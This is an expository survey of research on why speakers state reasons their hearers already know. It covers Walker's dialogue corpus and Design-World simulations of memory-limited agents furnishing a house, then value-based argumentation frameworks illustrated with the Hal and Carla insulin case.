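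Walker also considers a shorter version, in which the host returns to the certificates and goes straight to the eggs. The caller would need to make the same inference, but Walker judges that it would take more effort. An influential theory by Grosz and Sidner doesn't predict this difference, because it models attention as a stack, like a pile of papers. When a digression ends, the speakers remove it and find the earlier topic on top, with all its facts still available, however long the digression lasted. The theory therefore implies that the host didn't need to remind the caller of anything.

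Walker's judgment about the shorter version is plausible, but it is one reader's impression. She suggests measuring how quickly people respond with and without such reminders. The response times might also show whether a reminder puts the fact back into working memory directly or prompts the hearer to retrieve it from long-term memory, which she says can't be determined from a transcript.

The 12 percent figure covers only content that came up earlier in the same conversation. "He's Indian" would not count, because the people at lunch knew it before they started talking, so the figure doesn't measure how often speakers support proposals with facts that everyone knew beforehand. The setting could also affect the figure, since a radio host may repeat things for listeners who have just tuned in. Walker also checked whether people repeat themselves because they can't think of anything else to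 say. If they do, redundant utterances should come with long pauses and stumbles, but she found no sign of this.

### Inferences and paraphrases

To test the constraint on more than single examples, Walker compared explicit inferences with paraphrases. A paraphrase rewords one earlier utterance. An explicit inference combines several by a rule of logic, as when the host concluded from Joe's pension that he wasn't eligible for a retirement account. If people need salient premises to make an inference, they should state inferences soon after the premises come up. Paraphrases should be less restricted. Walker counted an antecedent as salient if it occurred within the last two turns:

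| | Explicit inferences | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedents salient | 24 | 43 |
| Antecedents not salient | 8 | 39 |

The antecedents were salient for 75 percent of the inferences and 52 percent of the paraphrases. If the two groups didn't differ in salience, a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time (chi-squared = 4.835, one degree of freedom).

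The result isn't strong. A common correction for small samples lowers the statistic to about 3.95, just above the 3.84 threshold for significance at this level. The test also treats all 114 utterances as independent, although the same host took part in every conversation and his habits could have affected many of them.

The table shows that speakers in this corpus tended to state inferences while the premises were fresh. It can't show that they were unable to draw inferences from older premises, because a transcript contains only the inferences that people said aloud. Speakers might also have used paraphrases to return to old topics, which would produce the same pattern even if memory had no effect on inference. In 8 of the 32 cases, someone stated an inference from premises that were more than two turns old, but the speaker may have kept them in mind or recalled them silently. Walker admits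 that the two-turn measure is imperfect, and chose it because other researchers could apply it in the same way. With this measure alone, we can't tell an exception to the constraint from an error in measuring salience.

### When stating the obvious misleads

Even if a reminder helps the hearer reason, it might make her wonder why the speaker bothered. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, investigated this in three experiments with 700 people each. Participants read short stories about routine activities. In one, John comes home from the grocery store and his roommate reports that he paid the cashier. Participants then rated how often John usually pays, from 0 for "never" to 100 for "always". For comparison, other participants rated the same story without the roommate's report. The averages across all the stories were:

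| Form of the remark | Rating without the remark | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 |

Many readers apparently decided that if paying was worth mentioning, John must not always do it. The effect was smaller when the wording didn't suggest that the speaker was making a point. In the experiment with the exclamation mark, the effect almost disappeared when the story had already said that John often didn't pay, because the remark then told readers something new. Grice had suspected that giving too much information might not break a real rule of conversation. These results suggest that hearers do notice the extra information, at least when the speaker draws attention to it.

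A reason the hearer already knows may be less likely to puzzle her than other redundant remarks, because its purpose is clear. At lunch, "He's Indian" obviously supported the advice to listen to Ramesh, so nobody had to look for another explanation. This is only a guess, because the experiments didn't test remarks offered as reasons, and they dealt with general knowledge instead of facts from earlier in a conversation. A speaker who announces "It's shorter!" to someone who walks down Walnut Street every day still risks making her wonder whether the other street is closed.

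### Walker's decision tree

Walker combined these considerations into a decision tree for a speaker A who wants a hearer B to accept a proposal. The first question is whether B would accept without having a warrant. If B would, A should include one only if the task requires it. If B wouldn't, the answer depends on what B knows and can easily recall:

| Would B accept without a warrant? | Further conditions | Should A say it? |
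|---|---|---|
| Yes | The task doesn't require a shared warrant | No |
| Yes | The task requires one | Yes |
| No | B doesn't know the warrant | Yes |
| No | B knows it, and it is salient | No |
| No | B knows it, but it isn't salient and B may fail to retrieve it | Yes |
| No | B knows it, it isn't salient, and retrieving it costs less than saying it | No |
| No | B knows it, it isn't salient, and saying it costs less than retrieving it | Yes |

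A speaker may give a reason the hearer already knows because some tasks require agents to agree on their reasons as well as their actions. If two people agree to take Walnut Street because it is shorter, both will know to reconsider when roadworks force a long detour. In a union negotiation, by contrast, the two sides can accept the same contract for different reasons.

The row about failing to retrieve the warrant explains the remark about Ramesh, and the earlier calculation extends to this case. Suppose the proposal is worth 60 to the hearer, but she would value it at only 45 if she forgot the warrant. Her rival option is still worth 50, so forgetting would make her choose it and lose 10. If there is a 30 percent chance that she will forget, a reminder is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, although it contains nothing she doesn't know. Franke and de Jager, in *The relevance of awareness*, formalize a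 similar idea for agents who have overlooked a possibility, and define how relevant becoming aware of it is to their decision.

Under the tree, A leaves out a warrant that is already salient for B, even when the task requires a shared warrant and B wouldn't accept the proposal without one. But B might have two reasons in mind and accept because of the other one. The pair would then agree on the street but not on why they chose it. The tree doesn't account for this possibility, or for the risk that a redundant remark will mislead.

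To use the tree, a speaker has to estimate what is in the hearer's working memory. Walker and Rambow suggest that people may use their own working memory as a guide. This should work fairly well for two people who have just had the same conversation, but less well if the speaker has been thinking about something the hearer hasn't, such as Ramesh's restaurant tips.

Walker presents the tree as a set of hypotheses that she finds completely plausible, but she says nobody had yet studied how the effort of remembering and inferring affects what people say. She couldn't test the hypotheses on the radio transcripts, because they don't record what a caller had in mind when the host spoke, or how much effort the caller would have needed to remember the rest of what they knew. Walker needed hearers whose memory she could set in advance, so she simulated them.

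## Simulated dialogues that test when giving reasons pays

In Walker's simulation, Design-World, two programs furnish an imaginary house by talking to each other. Walker could vary how much each program was able to recall and how much effort each message took, then run the same task with and without stated reasons.

### The furniture task

The house has a study and a living room, and each room needs four pieces of furniture. Each agent owns twelve pieces, and every piece has a color and a score between 10 and 56 points. Both agents know from the start which pieces exist and what they are worth, but neither knows which pieces the other owns (Walker, 1994, *Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies*).

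The agents take turns. An agent looks for pieces it could put in the current room and proposes the best one it can think of. Its partner then makes a counter-proposal or accepts the piece, often just by moving on to the next one, as Bill and Kim did. In one finished plan that Walker shows, the eight pieces are worth 434 points, an average of about 54 each.

The agents follow the IRMA design, with a limited working memory added, so they can reason only about facts they retrieve. An agent may propose a mediocre lamp because it has forgotten a better one, or try to use the same rug twice because it has forgotten that the rug is already in the study.

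### A memory with a search radius

Walker adapted the agent's memory from a model that Thomas Landauer published in 1975. The memory is a cube of 16 × 16 × 16 places, 4,096 in all, with a pointer that marks the current place. The agent stores each new fact at the pointer, which moves through the cube at random, a short distance at a time. Opposite faces of the cube are connected, so the pointer never reaches an edge.

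To retrieve a fact, the agent searches outward from the pointer up to a fixed radius, which Walker sets between 1 and 16. A radius of 1 covers seven places (the pointer's own and its six nearest neighbors), a radius of 3 covers 63, and a radius of 5 covers 231. Walker treats an agent with a radius of 16 as able to reach everything it knows.

This simple arrangement reproduces several features of human memory. Recent facts are easier to recall because they lie near the pointer. Repeated facts are easier to recall because the agent stores a new copy each time it encounters them. Facts learned together are stored close together, so an agent that finds one is likely to find the others.

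With a radius of 7, Landauer's model matched how well people remembered whether a word was on a list. Walker therefore assumed that people fall somewhere in the middle of the range, although nobody had tested them on the furniture task.

Agents with larger memories made better plans when there was no penalty for retrieval. But when agents lost a thousandth of a point for each place searched, those with the largest memories did about as well as those with medium-sized ones, because they searched so much.

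### Proposing with and without reasons

Walker compares two ways of making a proposal. Under the All-Implicit strategy, an agent proposes a piece without giving a reason to accept it. When Bill proposes putting the green rug in the study, he says who will place which piece in which room, but not what the piece is worth. Kim has to search her own memory for the rug's score, and when she answers by proposing the green lamp, Bill has to search his for the lamp's score.

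Under the Explicit-Warrant strategy, an agent states an action's score before proposing the action. In an example from Walker and Rambow, an agent called Ted tells his partner, Ben, "Putting in the green rug is worth 56", and then proposes putting it in the study. Ben replies that the green lamp is worth 55 and proposes adding that. Both agents already knew both scores, so these reasons are redundant, like telling people at lunch that Ramesh is Indian when they already know it.

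Ted gives the reason before the proposal because agents process one message at a time. If the proposal came first, Ben would have to check whether another message was waiting before deciding.

Ted gives a reason with every proposal, even when Ben already has the score in mind, and an All-Implicit agent never gives one. The experiments therefore compare two fixed policies and show when each does better on average, but they don't test every branch of Walker's decision tree.

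### What a conversation costs

Walker subtracts the effort of the conversation from the value of the plan:

performance = raw score − (message cost × messages) − (inference cost × inferences) − (retrieval cost × retrieval steps)

In the Standard version of the task, the raw score is the total value of the furniture the agents validly placed. A retrieval step is one place searched. The counts cover both agents, so a remark that takes the speaker a little effort and saves the hearer a lot is a gain for the pair.

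Suppose a message costs 1 point and a retrieval step costs 0.01. If Ben had to search all 4,096 places for the rug's score, the search would cost:

4,096 × 0.01 = 40.96

That is about the value of a fairly good piece of furniture. If Ted tells him the score, 1 point is deducted, and the score is then right beside Ben's pointer. At these rates, a reminder is worth giving if it saves more than 100 retrieval steps.

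Giving a reason for every proposal also adds at least eight messages, because a pair needs at least eight proposals to furnish the house with eight pieces. If each message subtracts 1 point, a plan worth 434 loses 8 points to the eight reasons, which hardly matters. At 10 points per message it loses 80, nearly a fifth of its value.

### When agreeing on the furniture is enough

Because the pointer moves at random, the same pair of agents can do well in one run and badly in the next. For each strategy in her 1994 experiments, Walker simulated 100 dialogues at each of nine radii between 1 and 16. She compared the results with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every score, the test compares the percentage of each strategy's dialogues that scored that much or less, and it uses the largest gap it finds. A gap of more than 19 percentage points is significant at the 5 percent level, and a gap of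 more than 23 points at the 1 percent level. She counted a strategy as beneficial or detrimental only if the difference was significant at two or more radii.

For her 1996 journal paper, Walker ran 200 dialogues for each of three memory ranges: short (radii 3 and 4), middle (6 and 7) and long (11 and 16). This time she compared average scores, and a difference was significant at the 5 percent level if the test statistic, F, exceeded 3.88.

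The table compares the results of pairs that always gave reasons with those of pairs that never did. It lists the costs of a message, an inference and a retrieval step, in that order.

| Must the agents agree on their reasons? | Costs | 1994 experiments | 1996 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1, 1, 0 | Reasons hurt at radii 3–5 (p < .05) | – |
| No | 0, 0, 0 | – | No significant difference |
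| No | 1, 1, 0.01 | Helped at radii of 3 and above (p < .01) | Helped in the middle range (p < .002) |
| No | 10, 0, 0 | Hurt at radii 1–5 (p < .01) | Hurt in the short and long ranges (p < .01) |
| Yes | 1, 1, 0.01 | Helped at radii 2–11 (p < .01) | – |
| Yes | 0, 0, 0 | – | Helped in all ranges (p < .05 or better) |
| Yes | 10, 0, 0 | Helped at radii 3–11 (p < .01) | Helped in the short and middle ranges (p < .002), hurt in the long range (p < .01) |

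The text of Walker's conference paper describes retrieval as costing one tenth as much as a message, but the figure caption gives 0.01, which is one hundredth. The table uses 0.01, which Walker's other 1994 paper also gives for what appears to be the same experiment.

When retrieval took no effort, reasons made agents with short memories do worse. Walker had expected reasons to help these agents most, because they were the most likely to forget a score. Her explanation is that each score an agent hears takes up room near its pointer and can push other facts out of reach. In this task, an agent gains more from remembering what furniture it has than from knowing exactly what each piece is worth.

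The explanation is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it. Retrieval carried no penalty in those dialogues, but each message still deducted a point, so the extra messages alone would have lowered the scores. When Walker removed the penalty for messages as well, giving reasons no longer lowered scores significantly. The effect came closest to significance in the middle range (F = 2.79). In that experiment, the agents' memory capacity mattered far more (F = 336.63) than whether they gave reasons (F = 1.92).

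A penalty of 0.01 for each retrieval step was enough to make reasons worthwhile. Each reason must have saved the hearer several searches, because saving one would not make up for the penalty for sending a message. With a radius of 3, an agent can search at most 63 places, for a total penalty of 0.63, which is less than the penalty for a message. Walker also found that reasons still helped at radii of 11 and 16 when the penalty per step was only 0.0001. At that rate, even searching the whole memory adds a penalty of just 0.41. Reasons could save several searches because agents compare several pieces before they decide, and a recently mentioned score is still easy to retrieve for the next comparison.

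The size of this benefit at other radii is less certain. The 1994 test found a difference at every radius from 3 upward. In the 1996 test, average scores hardly differed in the short range (F = 0.27), and the advantage in the long range wasn't significant (F = 2.07). Walker and Jordan's *Design-World* also reports no difference at radii 3 to 5 in a plot with the same costs. The two tests may disagree because the 1994 one, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, also responds to how widely the scores spread, while the 1996 one compares only averages. All the results show that reasons help at radii of 6 and 7, where Walker expected people to fall.

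When each message lost a pair 10 points and nothing else was penalized, giving reasons usually lowered the score, as expected. But Walker found no difference in the middle range (F = 0.12). If giving reasons had only added eight messages to each dialogue, these pairs should have lost about 80 points too. Perhaps the reasons also saved messages by preventing mistaken rejections. When Kim rejected the green couch, for example, Bill needed two more messages to remind her of its value and propose it again.

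### When the agents must agree on their reasons

In another version of the task, which Walker calls Zero-NonMatching-Beliefs, a plan scores nothing unless the agents agree on the reason for every piece in it. This version represents plans that have to survive a change of circumstances. In Walker's example, a union accepts a shorter working week because it brings extra overtime pay, and the company accepts it because it lowers insurance premiums. If the premiums stopped depending on hours, only the company would want to reopen the agreement.

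Giving reasons still helped in this task when each message took 10 points off the score. Walker writes that this was "to my great surprise", but the size of the stakes helps explain it. If a plan is worth 434 points, giving reasons at a deduction of 80 points raises the expected score as long as it increases the chance of full agreement by more than about 18 percentage points.

Agents that don't give reasons can easily fail to agree on them. An agent that can think of only one suitable piece accepts it without looking up its score, because it assumes that any furniture is better than none. It then has no belief about the score that could match its partner's. An agent with a long memory usually retrieves the score anyway, which is why high message costs made giving reasons harmful in the long memory range (F = 7.56) but not in the others.

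The task favors the Explicit-Warrant strategy because it rewards agents for sharing exactly the beliefs that this strategy has them state, so some benefit was expected. The more useful finding is how much it took to cancel that benefit, because a designer might otherwise assume that two agents with the same information will end up with the same reasons.

Repeating other facts didn't help, because a reminder has to concern something the hearer is about to use. In her other 1994 paper, Walker tested agents that pointed out after each decision which piece they had just used up. In the task that required shared reasons, these agents did worse than All-Implicit agents at radii of 1 and 3 (p < .01). Walker attributes this to the remarks displacing the scores the agents needed to remember.

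### Harder inferences and costly mistakes

The Standard task requires very little inference. An agent needs only one fact to see that it has a piece and another to judge what the piece is worth. In the 1996 paper, Walker made the reasoning harder by giving points only for matched pairs (two pieces of the same color). A pair earns the scores of both pieces plus 50 points, but only if both agents notice the match.

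To notice a match between rooms, an agent must keep four facts in mind at once: that they agreed on a piece for the study, that another piece would go in the living room, that the two have the same color, and that the rooms are different. Matches within a room also take four facts, but the agents finish one room before they start the next, so they can usually still remember the earlier piece.

In this task, Walker tested agents that mention the earlier piece before proposing its match. One agent says, "We agreed to put the purple couch in the study", and then proposes a purple rug for the living room. The agent reminds its partner of the couch but leaves the partner to infer that the rug matches it.

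She also tested a task in which a single mistake ruins the whole plan. If an agent plans to use a rug that is already in the other room, for example, the pair loses only the points for that rug in the Standard task, but scores zero for the whole plan in the Zero-Invalids task. A furnished room is still usable without one of its chairs, but the Zero-Invalids task is more like building a tower, which needs every block beneath the top one.

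Here Walker tests a strategy she calls Close-Consequence, in which the reminder comes after a decision instead of before it. One agent in each pair closes the discussion of a piece by saying that they have agreed on it and "we no longer have green rug".

The table compares each kind of reminder with the All-Implicit strategy. The numbers in brackets are F values, and processing costs are zero unless the table lists them.

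| Reminder | Task | Short memory | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier piece | Matches within a room | Helped (4.47) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| The earlier piece | Matches between rooms | Helped (21.94) | Helped (7.71) | Helped (38.85) |
| The earlier piece | Matches between rooms, messages cost 10 | Helped (19.10) | Helped (3.94) | Helped (10.46) |
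| The used piece | Standard | Hurt (8.70) | No significant difference (0.44) | Helped (171.71) |
| The used piece | Zero-Invalids | No significant difference (3.64) | Helped (26.62) | Helped (267.72) |

Reminders of the earlier piece helped much more when the match was between rooms, where the agents were more likely to have forgotten it. They also helped agents with long memories, which Walker hadn't expected because these agents could retrieve all four facts on their own. The trouble was that these agents could see too many matches. If the study already contained a purple couch and a purple lamp, one agent might pair the new rug with the couch and the other with the lamp. With a reminder, the hearer knew which match the speaker had in mind. Walker suggests that a small working memory may help people in the same way, because two people who can hold only a few facts in mind, and have just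 heard the same ones, will tend to draw the same conclusions.

Walker's discourse inference constraint is the hypothesis that people draw inferences only from facts they currently have in mind. She built her agents so that they could reason only from facts they had retrieved, so the results for matched pairs show what follows if the constraint is true. She considers these results strong support for the constraint, but they support it less directly than she suggests. Whether it is true of people still depends on evidence from people, such as the rather weak pattern she found in the radio dialogues.

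The best evidence for displacement comes from reminders about already used pieces in the Standard task. Messages carried no penalty there, so the harm to agents with short memories must have come from the reminders' effect on their plans. According to Walker, the reminders pushed facts about furniture the agents could still have used out of memory. Remembering another usable piece helped these agents more than avoiding an occasional mistake.

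The large benefit for agents with long memories comes from a peculiarity of the model, which is that agents never erase anything. "I have the green rug" stays in memory after the rug is in place, perhaps in several copies. An agent that searches its whole memory finds all the old copies and may believe them, whereas an agent that searches only nearby memory finds mostly recent news. Repeating that the rug is gone makes the agent more likely to believe this than the old copies. Walker isn't sure that people make this mistake, but she says she often believes there are eggs in her refrigerator when she used them in a quiche the night before.

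In the Zero-Invalids task, the same reminders no longer did significant harm to agents with short memories, and they helped all the others. In the summary of results, Walker counts them as helpful at every range, but the apparent benefit for short memories falls below the threshold of 3.88. In Walker's 1994 version, which penalized both messages and retrieval, these reminders helped at radii 3 to 6.

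Stating scores was less useful when mistakes were heavily penalized. It still helped at radii of 5, 6, 7 and 11, but it hurt at radii of 1 and 2. This makes sense, because knowing that a rug is worth 56 points doesn't remind anyone that it is already in the study.

### Deciding when to remind

An agent that can choose when to give reasons should do better than one that always or never gives them. In *Deciding to Remind During Collaborative Problem Solving*, Jordan and Walker (1996) compared several ways for a simulated agent to make this choice. Their results supported the hypotheses that an agent should mention something its partner already knows only when this reduces the total effort of solving the problem, and that it can use its own attention as a guide to its partner's.

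The result about attention supports Walker and Rambow's suggestion that speakers may use their own working memory as a guide. If Ted has to search for the rug's score, he can guess that Ben would have to as well. But a speaker who remembers everything would underestimate how often a forgetful partner needs help.

In most of her experiments, Walker gave both agents the same radius. In pilot studies, she also tried some unequal pairs, using a strategy in which agents list all the pieces they know of before starting on a room. This doesn't help two equally limited agents, because the lists displace other useful facts. But if one agent can remember everything, its forgetful partner can benefit by telling it important facts before forgetting them, much as someone might ask a friend to remember where they parked.

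### How far the results apply

Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen warned in 1993 that simulations can become "experimentation in the small", with results that hold only in the miniature world that produced them. Walker answers that she varied features found in almost any joint task: how many facts an inference needs, how far the agents must agree, and how much a mistake matters. That is a good defence of the general pattern, but not of the particular radii, which depend on the size of the cube and the number of facts in it.

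A more serious limitation is that the agents can disagree only because of what they can remember. Both know every score from the start, and both want the highest total. When Ted says that the rug is worth 56 points, Ben can't doubt the figure or object that he dislikes green, so Ted's reason can only remind him of something, not persuade him. The radio caller, by contrast, refused the two-and-a-half-year certificate because of her age, and hearing the interest rate again would not have changed her mind.

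Walker and Rambow acknowledge part of this problem when they note that people judge actions by competing standards with no common scale. In their example, a speaker disliked the shorter route to work. Someone could test this in the same simulation. Walker and Jordan suggest it as an exercise for students, who would give the agents different ways of evaluating a plan and new strategies for resolving the resulting conflicts. They might find that a reason that helps a like-minded partner doesn't help one with other priorities.

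The simulated agents also take every remark at face value. Unlike Kravtchenko and Demberg's readers, Ben never wonders why Ted tells him something he already knows, so the formula leaves out one risk of stating the obvious.

Another difficulty is that Walker chose the costs herself, and she says it doesn't make sense to fix their absolute values in relation to human thought. Only their size relative to each other and to the furniture scores matters. If every piece were worth ten times as much, a message that costs 10 points would matter no more than one that costs 1 point does now. Raising the cost of retrieval from zero to a hundredth of a point can turn a harmful policy into a helpful one, so the experiments can't show how often people would benefit from redundant reasons. To find that out, we would need to know how much harder it is for a person to remember a fact than to listen to a short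 sentence.

The effort a dialogue takes is easier to measure for language models, because a designer can count the tokens, or pieces of text, that each message adds. The effort would also add up differently, because a model usually processes the whole conversation again on each turn. A reason in the first message therefore adds to the work of every later turn as well.

In Huang and Zhang's experiment, written derivations helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep its correct answers under pressure. This fits Walker's finding that keeping a reason in view can help, although the model was responding to a user, not planning with another agent. The comparison also measured how well the answers held up, not whether the longer replies were worth the extra tokens. A closer test of Walker's results would penalize two models for every token they used while planning something together, and vary only whether they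 stated reasons that both could already find in their instructions.

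## Reasons for and against an action as arguments

Walker's simulated agents can settle a disagreement about a couch by recalling its score, but the speaker who disliked the shorter route to work had no such score. She and her companion could compare the routes numerically only after agreeing how many minutes a pleasant street is worth.

They could instead treat each reason as an argument that other arguments can challenge. A reason for a proposal then justifies it until a specific challenge defeats it. Atkinson (2005), in *What Should We Do?*, developed this approach for autonomous programs that make, question and defend proposals. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, avoid giving each program a fixed utility function because, following the philosopher John Searle, they hold that people usually work out their preferences while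 reasoning about what to do, rather than beforehand.

### From a goal to an action

The simplest argument for an action has two premises and a conclusion:

- I have a goal, G.
- Doing A would bring about G.
- So I should do A.

In *Goal-Based Reasoning for Argumentation*, Walton treats this as the basic form of practical reasoning but thinks it is too simple on its own. His example is an inference from Aristotle: I should make something good, a house is something good, so at once I make a house. Walton calls this reasoning "breathless" because the agent acts without considering other options or the cost.

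An agent can accept both premises and still reasonably reject the conclusion. Suppose someone has to be in London at 4:15 and the 2:30 train would get him there. He may still not take the 2:30, because he prefers an earlier train, has something more important to do, or wants to avoid some other consequence of the journey.

Walton therefore pairs the scheme with "critical questions", which a hearer can use to challenge any argument of this form. *A dialogue model of belief* lists five: whether there are conflicting goals, whether other actions would achieve G, which action is most efficient, whether A is possible in practice, and what else A would lead to. Asking one of these questions casts doubt on the conclusion, and a suitable answer restores it.

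This lets a hearer delay any proposal by asking one question after another. Atkinson and colleagues accept that discussion can always reopen, so an agent with limited time needs a rule for when to stop, as it does when deciding whether to reconsider an intention.

### What the goal is for

Atkinson and colleagues found Walton's word "goal" ambiguous. In their example, a man in Liverpool wants to say goodbye to a friend who is about to leave London for Australia. He could say that he is taking the 1:30 train in order to be in London by 4:15, to see his friend, or for the sake of friendship. They separate these reasons in a scheme with five parts:

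| Part of the argument | In the example | Another way to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Present circumstances | He is in Liverpool, and his friend is about to leave London | – |
| Action | He takes the 1:30 train | – |
| New circumstances | He is in London by 4:15 | Drive to London |
| Goal | He sees his friend before he leaves | Say goodbye at Heathrow Airport |
| Value | Friendship | Phone and apologize |

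A value here is a purpose, such as friendship, liberty or health, rather than a number. It explains why the agent wants the goal. Someone who suggests a phone call instead of a meeting drops the goal but respects the value behind it. A companion who knows only that the man wants to be in London can't make that suggestion, so stating the value makes it easier for other people to help.

### Seventeen ways to object

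With the goal split into parts, Walton's four original questions became sixteen, and a later paper added one about other agents. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, give the full list. Fifteen of the questions fall into four groups:

| What the hearer doubts | Questions |
|---|---|
| Is the situation as described? | Are the stated circumstances true? Are they even possible? |
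| Would the action work? | Is the action possible? Would it produce the new circumstances, and are those possible? Would they achieve the goal, and can anyone achieve it? Would the goal promote the value? Could other agents change the outcome? |
| Is there a better option? | Is there another way to produce the same circumstances, achieve the same goal or promote the same value? Would the action rule out another one that promotes a different value? |
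| Does it harm a value? | Would a side effect work against the value the speaker gave? Would one work against a different value? |

Another question is whether the stated value is legitimate. The last is whether the action would also promote some other value. This can raise doubts about the speaker's motive, even though it sounds like a point in the action's favor. For example, drivers might suspect that a government wants speed cameras to raise money rather than to save lives.

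A speaker can use the groups to work out what kind of reply an objection needs. When Joe told the radio host that retirement accounts had only started this year, he doubted that the action had been possible, and the host could answer with a fact. The caller who refused a long certificate because of her age seems to have doubted that it would serve what she cared about. More facts about the certificate wouldn't answer her unless they connected it with something she valued.

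### Which arguments an agent can accept together

Challenges can themselves face challenges, so an agent needs a way to work out which arguments survive. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, provided the standard method. It ignores what the arguments are about and uses only a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, sets out the main definitions:

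- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member.
- A conflict-free set is admissible if, whenever an argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument in return.
- An admissible set is a preferred extension if adding any more arguments would stop it from being admissible.

A preferred extension is a position that someone can hold consistently and defend against every attack. If the attacks never form a loop, there is only one, and the agent can find it easily by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, discarding the arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeating with what is left.

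Loops of attacks can produce several positions. If an argument for Walnut Street and an argument for Chestnut Street attack each other, each forms a preferred extension by itself. Dung's framework gives no reason to choose between them, so the walkers face the same problem as Buridan's ass.

Bench-Capon adds values in order to supply a reason. He labels each argument with the value it promotes, and each agent ranks the values. An attack now succeeds only under this condition:

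A defeats B for an agent if A attacks B and the agent doesn't rank B's value above A's.

Suppose one argument is that the pair should take Walnut Street to save time, and another is that they shouldn't because the street is unpleasant. The second defeats the first for someone who cares more about a pleasant walk, but not for someone who cares more about time. A speaker should therefore look for a reason that appeals to the hearer's values, even if a different reason convinced the speaker.

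### Two defensible decisions about insulin

Bench-Capon's main example comes from legal theory. Hal, who has diabetes, loses his insulin in an accident that isn't his fault. Before he falls into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, who also has diabetes. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The example has four arguments:

| Argument | What it attacks | Value |
|---|---|---|
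| A: Hal may take the insulin, because people may use others' property to save their own lives | – | Life |
| B: It is wrong to infringe other people's property rights | A | Property |
| C: If Hal compensates Carla, he hasn't infringed her rights | B | Property |
| D: Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, so he needn't pay even if he can | C | Life |

In Dung's framework, an agent accepts D because nothing attacks it. D defeats C, the only argument attacking B, so the agent also accepts B, which defeats A. Hal then has no justification for taking the insulin. This is strange because D was only meant to excuse him from paying.

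Imagine two agents in Hal's position. The first ranks life above property. For this agent, D defeats C, so nothing defeats B. But B's attack on A fails, because A promotes the higher value. The agent accepts A, B and D, so it takes the insulin and doesn't compensate Carla.

The second agent ranks property above life, so D's attack on C fails. C defeats B, which leaves A undefeated. The agent therefore accepts A, C and D, and it takes the insulin and pays for it. D is accepted because nothing attacks it, but it doesn't affect the decision. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call an argument like this "ineffective".

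Both decisions are defensible because each agent has considered the same four arguments and can answer every attack that succeeds under its own ranking. The agents also agree on the urgent question, since A survives under either ranking. Bench-Capon calls such an argument "objectively acceptable". People with different priorities can agree on an action it supports without first settling which value matters more.

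The method also suits an agent with little time. Once an agent has ranked its values, it has exactly one preferred extension and can find it quickly, unless some loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Checking every possible ranking is harder, since even five values have 120 rankings. Deciding whether any ranking would make an argument acceptable is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

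But before the method can start, the agents have to agree on what the arguments are and which ones attack which, and Bench-Capon assumes that they do. Someone who thought that being too poor to pay was irrelevant to people who can pay would deny that D attacks C, and the ranking of values couldn't settle that dispute.

### Facts come first

Hal might also endanger Carla by using her insulin. This gives a new argument, F, which attacks A and promotes life. If Carla has plenty of insulin, that fact attacks F. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every agent must rank first, because an agent that ranked its other values above the facts would be thinking wishfully. The BOID design puts beliefs before desires for the same reason.

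If nobody knows how much insulin Carla has, the claim that she has plenty and the claim that she does not have plenty attack each other, so even an agent with a fixed ranking of values can have two preferred extensions. The agent's values don't justify choosing the more convenient one. Hal needs to look at Carla's supply. If he finds plenty, the danger argument fails for both agents, which settles the factual dispute. They still disagree about paying her, and checking her supply again won't resolve that.

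Atkinson and Bench-Capon expect agents with enough information to agree about the facts, because there is only one world for their beliefs to match. They accept that these agents may still reasonably want different futures. In *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments About Action*, an agent therefore resolves its uncertainty about the situation before it argues about what to do.

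The separation is harder to achieve than it looks from the labels. If Carla has very little insulin, the agent that ranks life first now leaves it alone, because F defeats A. But in Bench-Capon's version, C also attacks F, on the grounds that proper compensation would remove the danger to Carla. An agent that ranks property first therefore takes the insulin and pays. That seems wrong, because money protects Carla only if she can buy more insulin in time. Whether she can is a question of fact, which is easy to miss when the argument is labelled "property". A hearer could expose the problem by asking whether paying Carla would really remove the danger. The later *Taking the Long View*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, develops schemes that separate facts, values and preferences more clearly.

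### Speed cameras or driver education

A larger example shows how much can depend on the ranking. Atkinson and Bench-Capon imagine the British government choosing between installing speed cameras and educating drivers. Suppose everyone accepts that drivers would slow down and that this would save lives. Both policies then promote life and compliance with the law, but cameras intrude on privacy, which counts against freedom, and education puts a strain on the budget. Under their rules, the decision varies as follows:

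| Ranking, from highest to lowest | Decision |
|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom, compliance | Install cameras |
| Budget, freedom, life, compliance | Do nothing |
| Freedom, life, budget, compliance | Educate drivers |

They write that the government would also choose education if it ranked freedom first, then budget, life and compliance. This doesn't follow from their rule. If budget outranks life, the objection about money defeats every argument for education, and the privacy objection has already defeated the arguments for cameras, so the government would do nothing.

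Changing the facts can change the justification without changing the decision. If drivers ignored the cameras, a government with the first ranking would still install them, but only because they helped its budget.

### How likely and how large

A government that ranks budget above life must reject education even if it costs only a thousand pounds and would save hundreds of lives. Ranking life first has the opposite fault, because a proposal with a tiny chance of saving one life would withstand any objection about money. Checking which arguments survive leaves out the probability and size of the consequences, which expected utility was designed to include. Galliers's strictly ordered filters have a similar weakness.

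In the original method, each argument promotes only one value. *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* extends the method to arguments that promote several. The original method also covers only the situation immediately after the action, a limit that *Taking the Long View* removes.

One defense of leaving out numbers is that agents often don't have them. In *Value-Based Arguments in the Dictator Game*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon say their method has the advantage of needing no estimates of utilities or weights, so preferences can emerge from the reasoning. This is a good defense for an agent that knows only that it cares more about health than money, but it doesn't help one that knows one treatment is a thousand times riskier than another and can't use that information.

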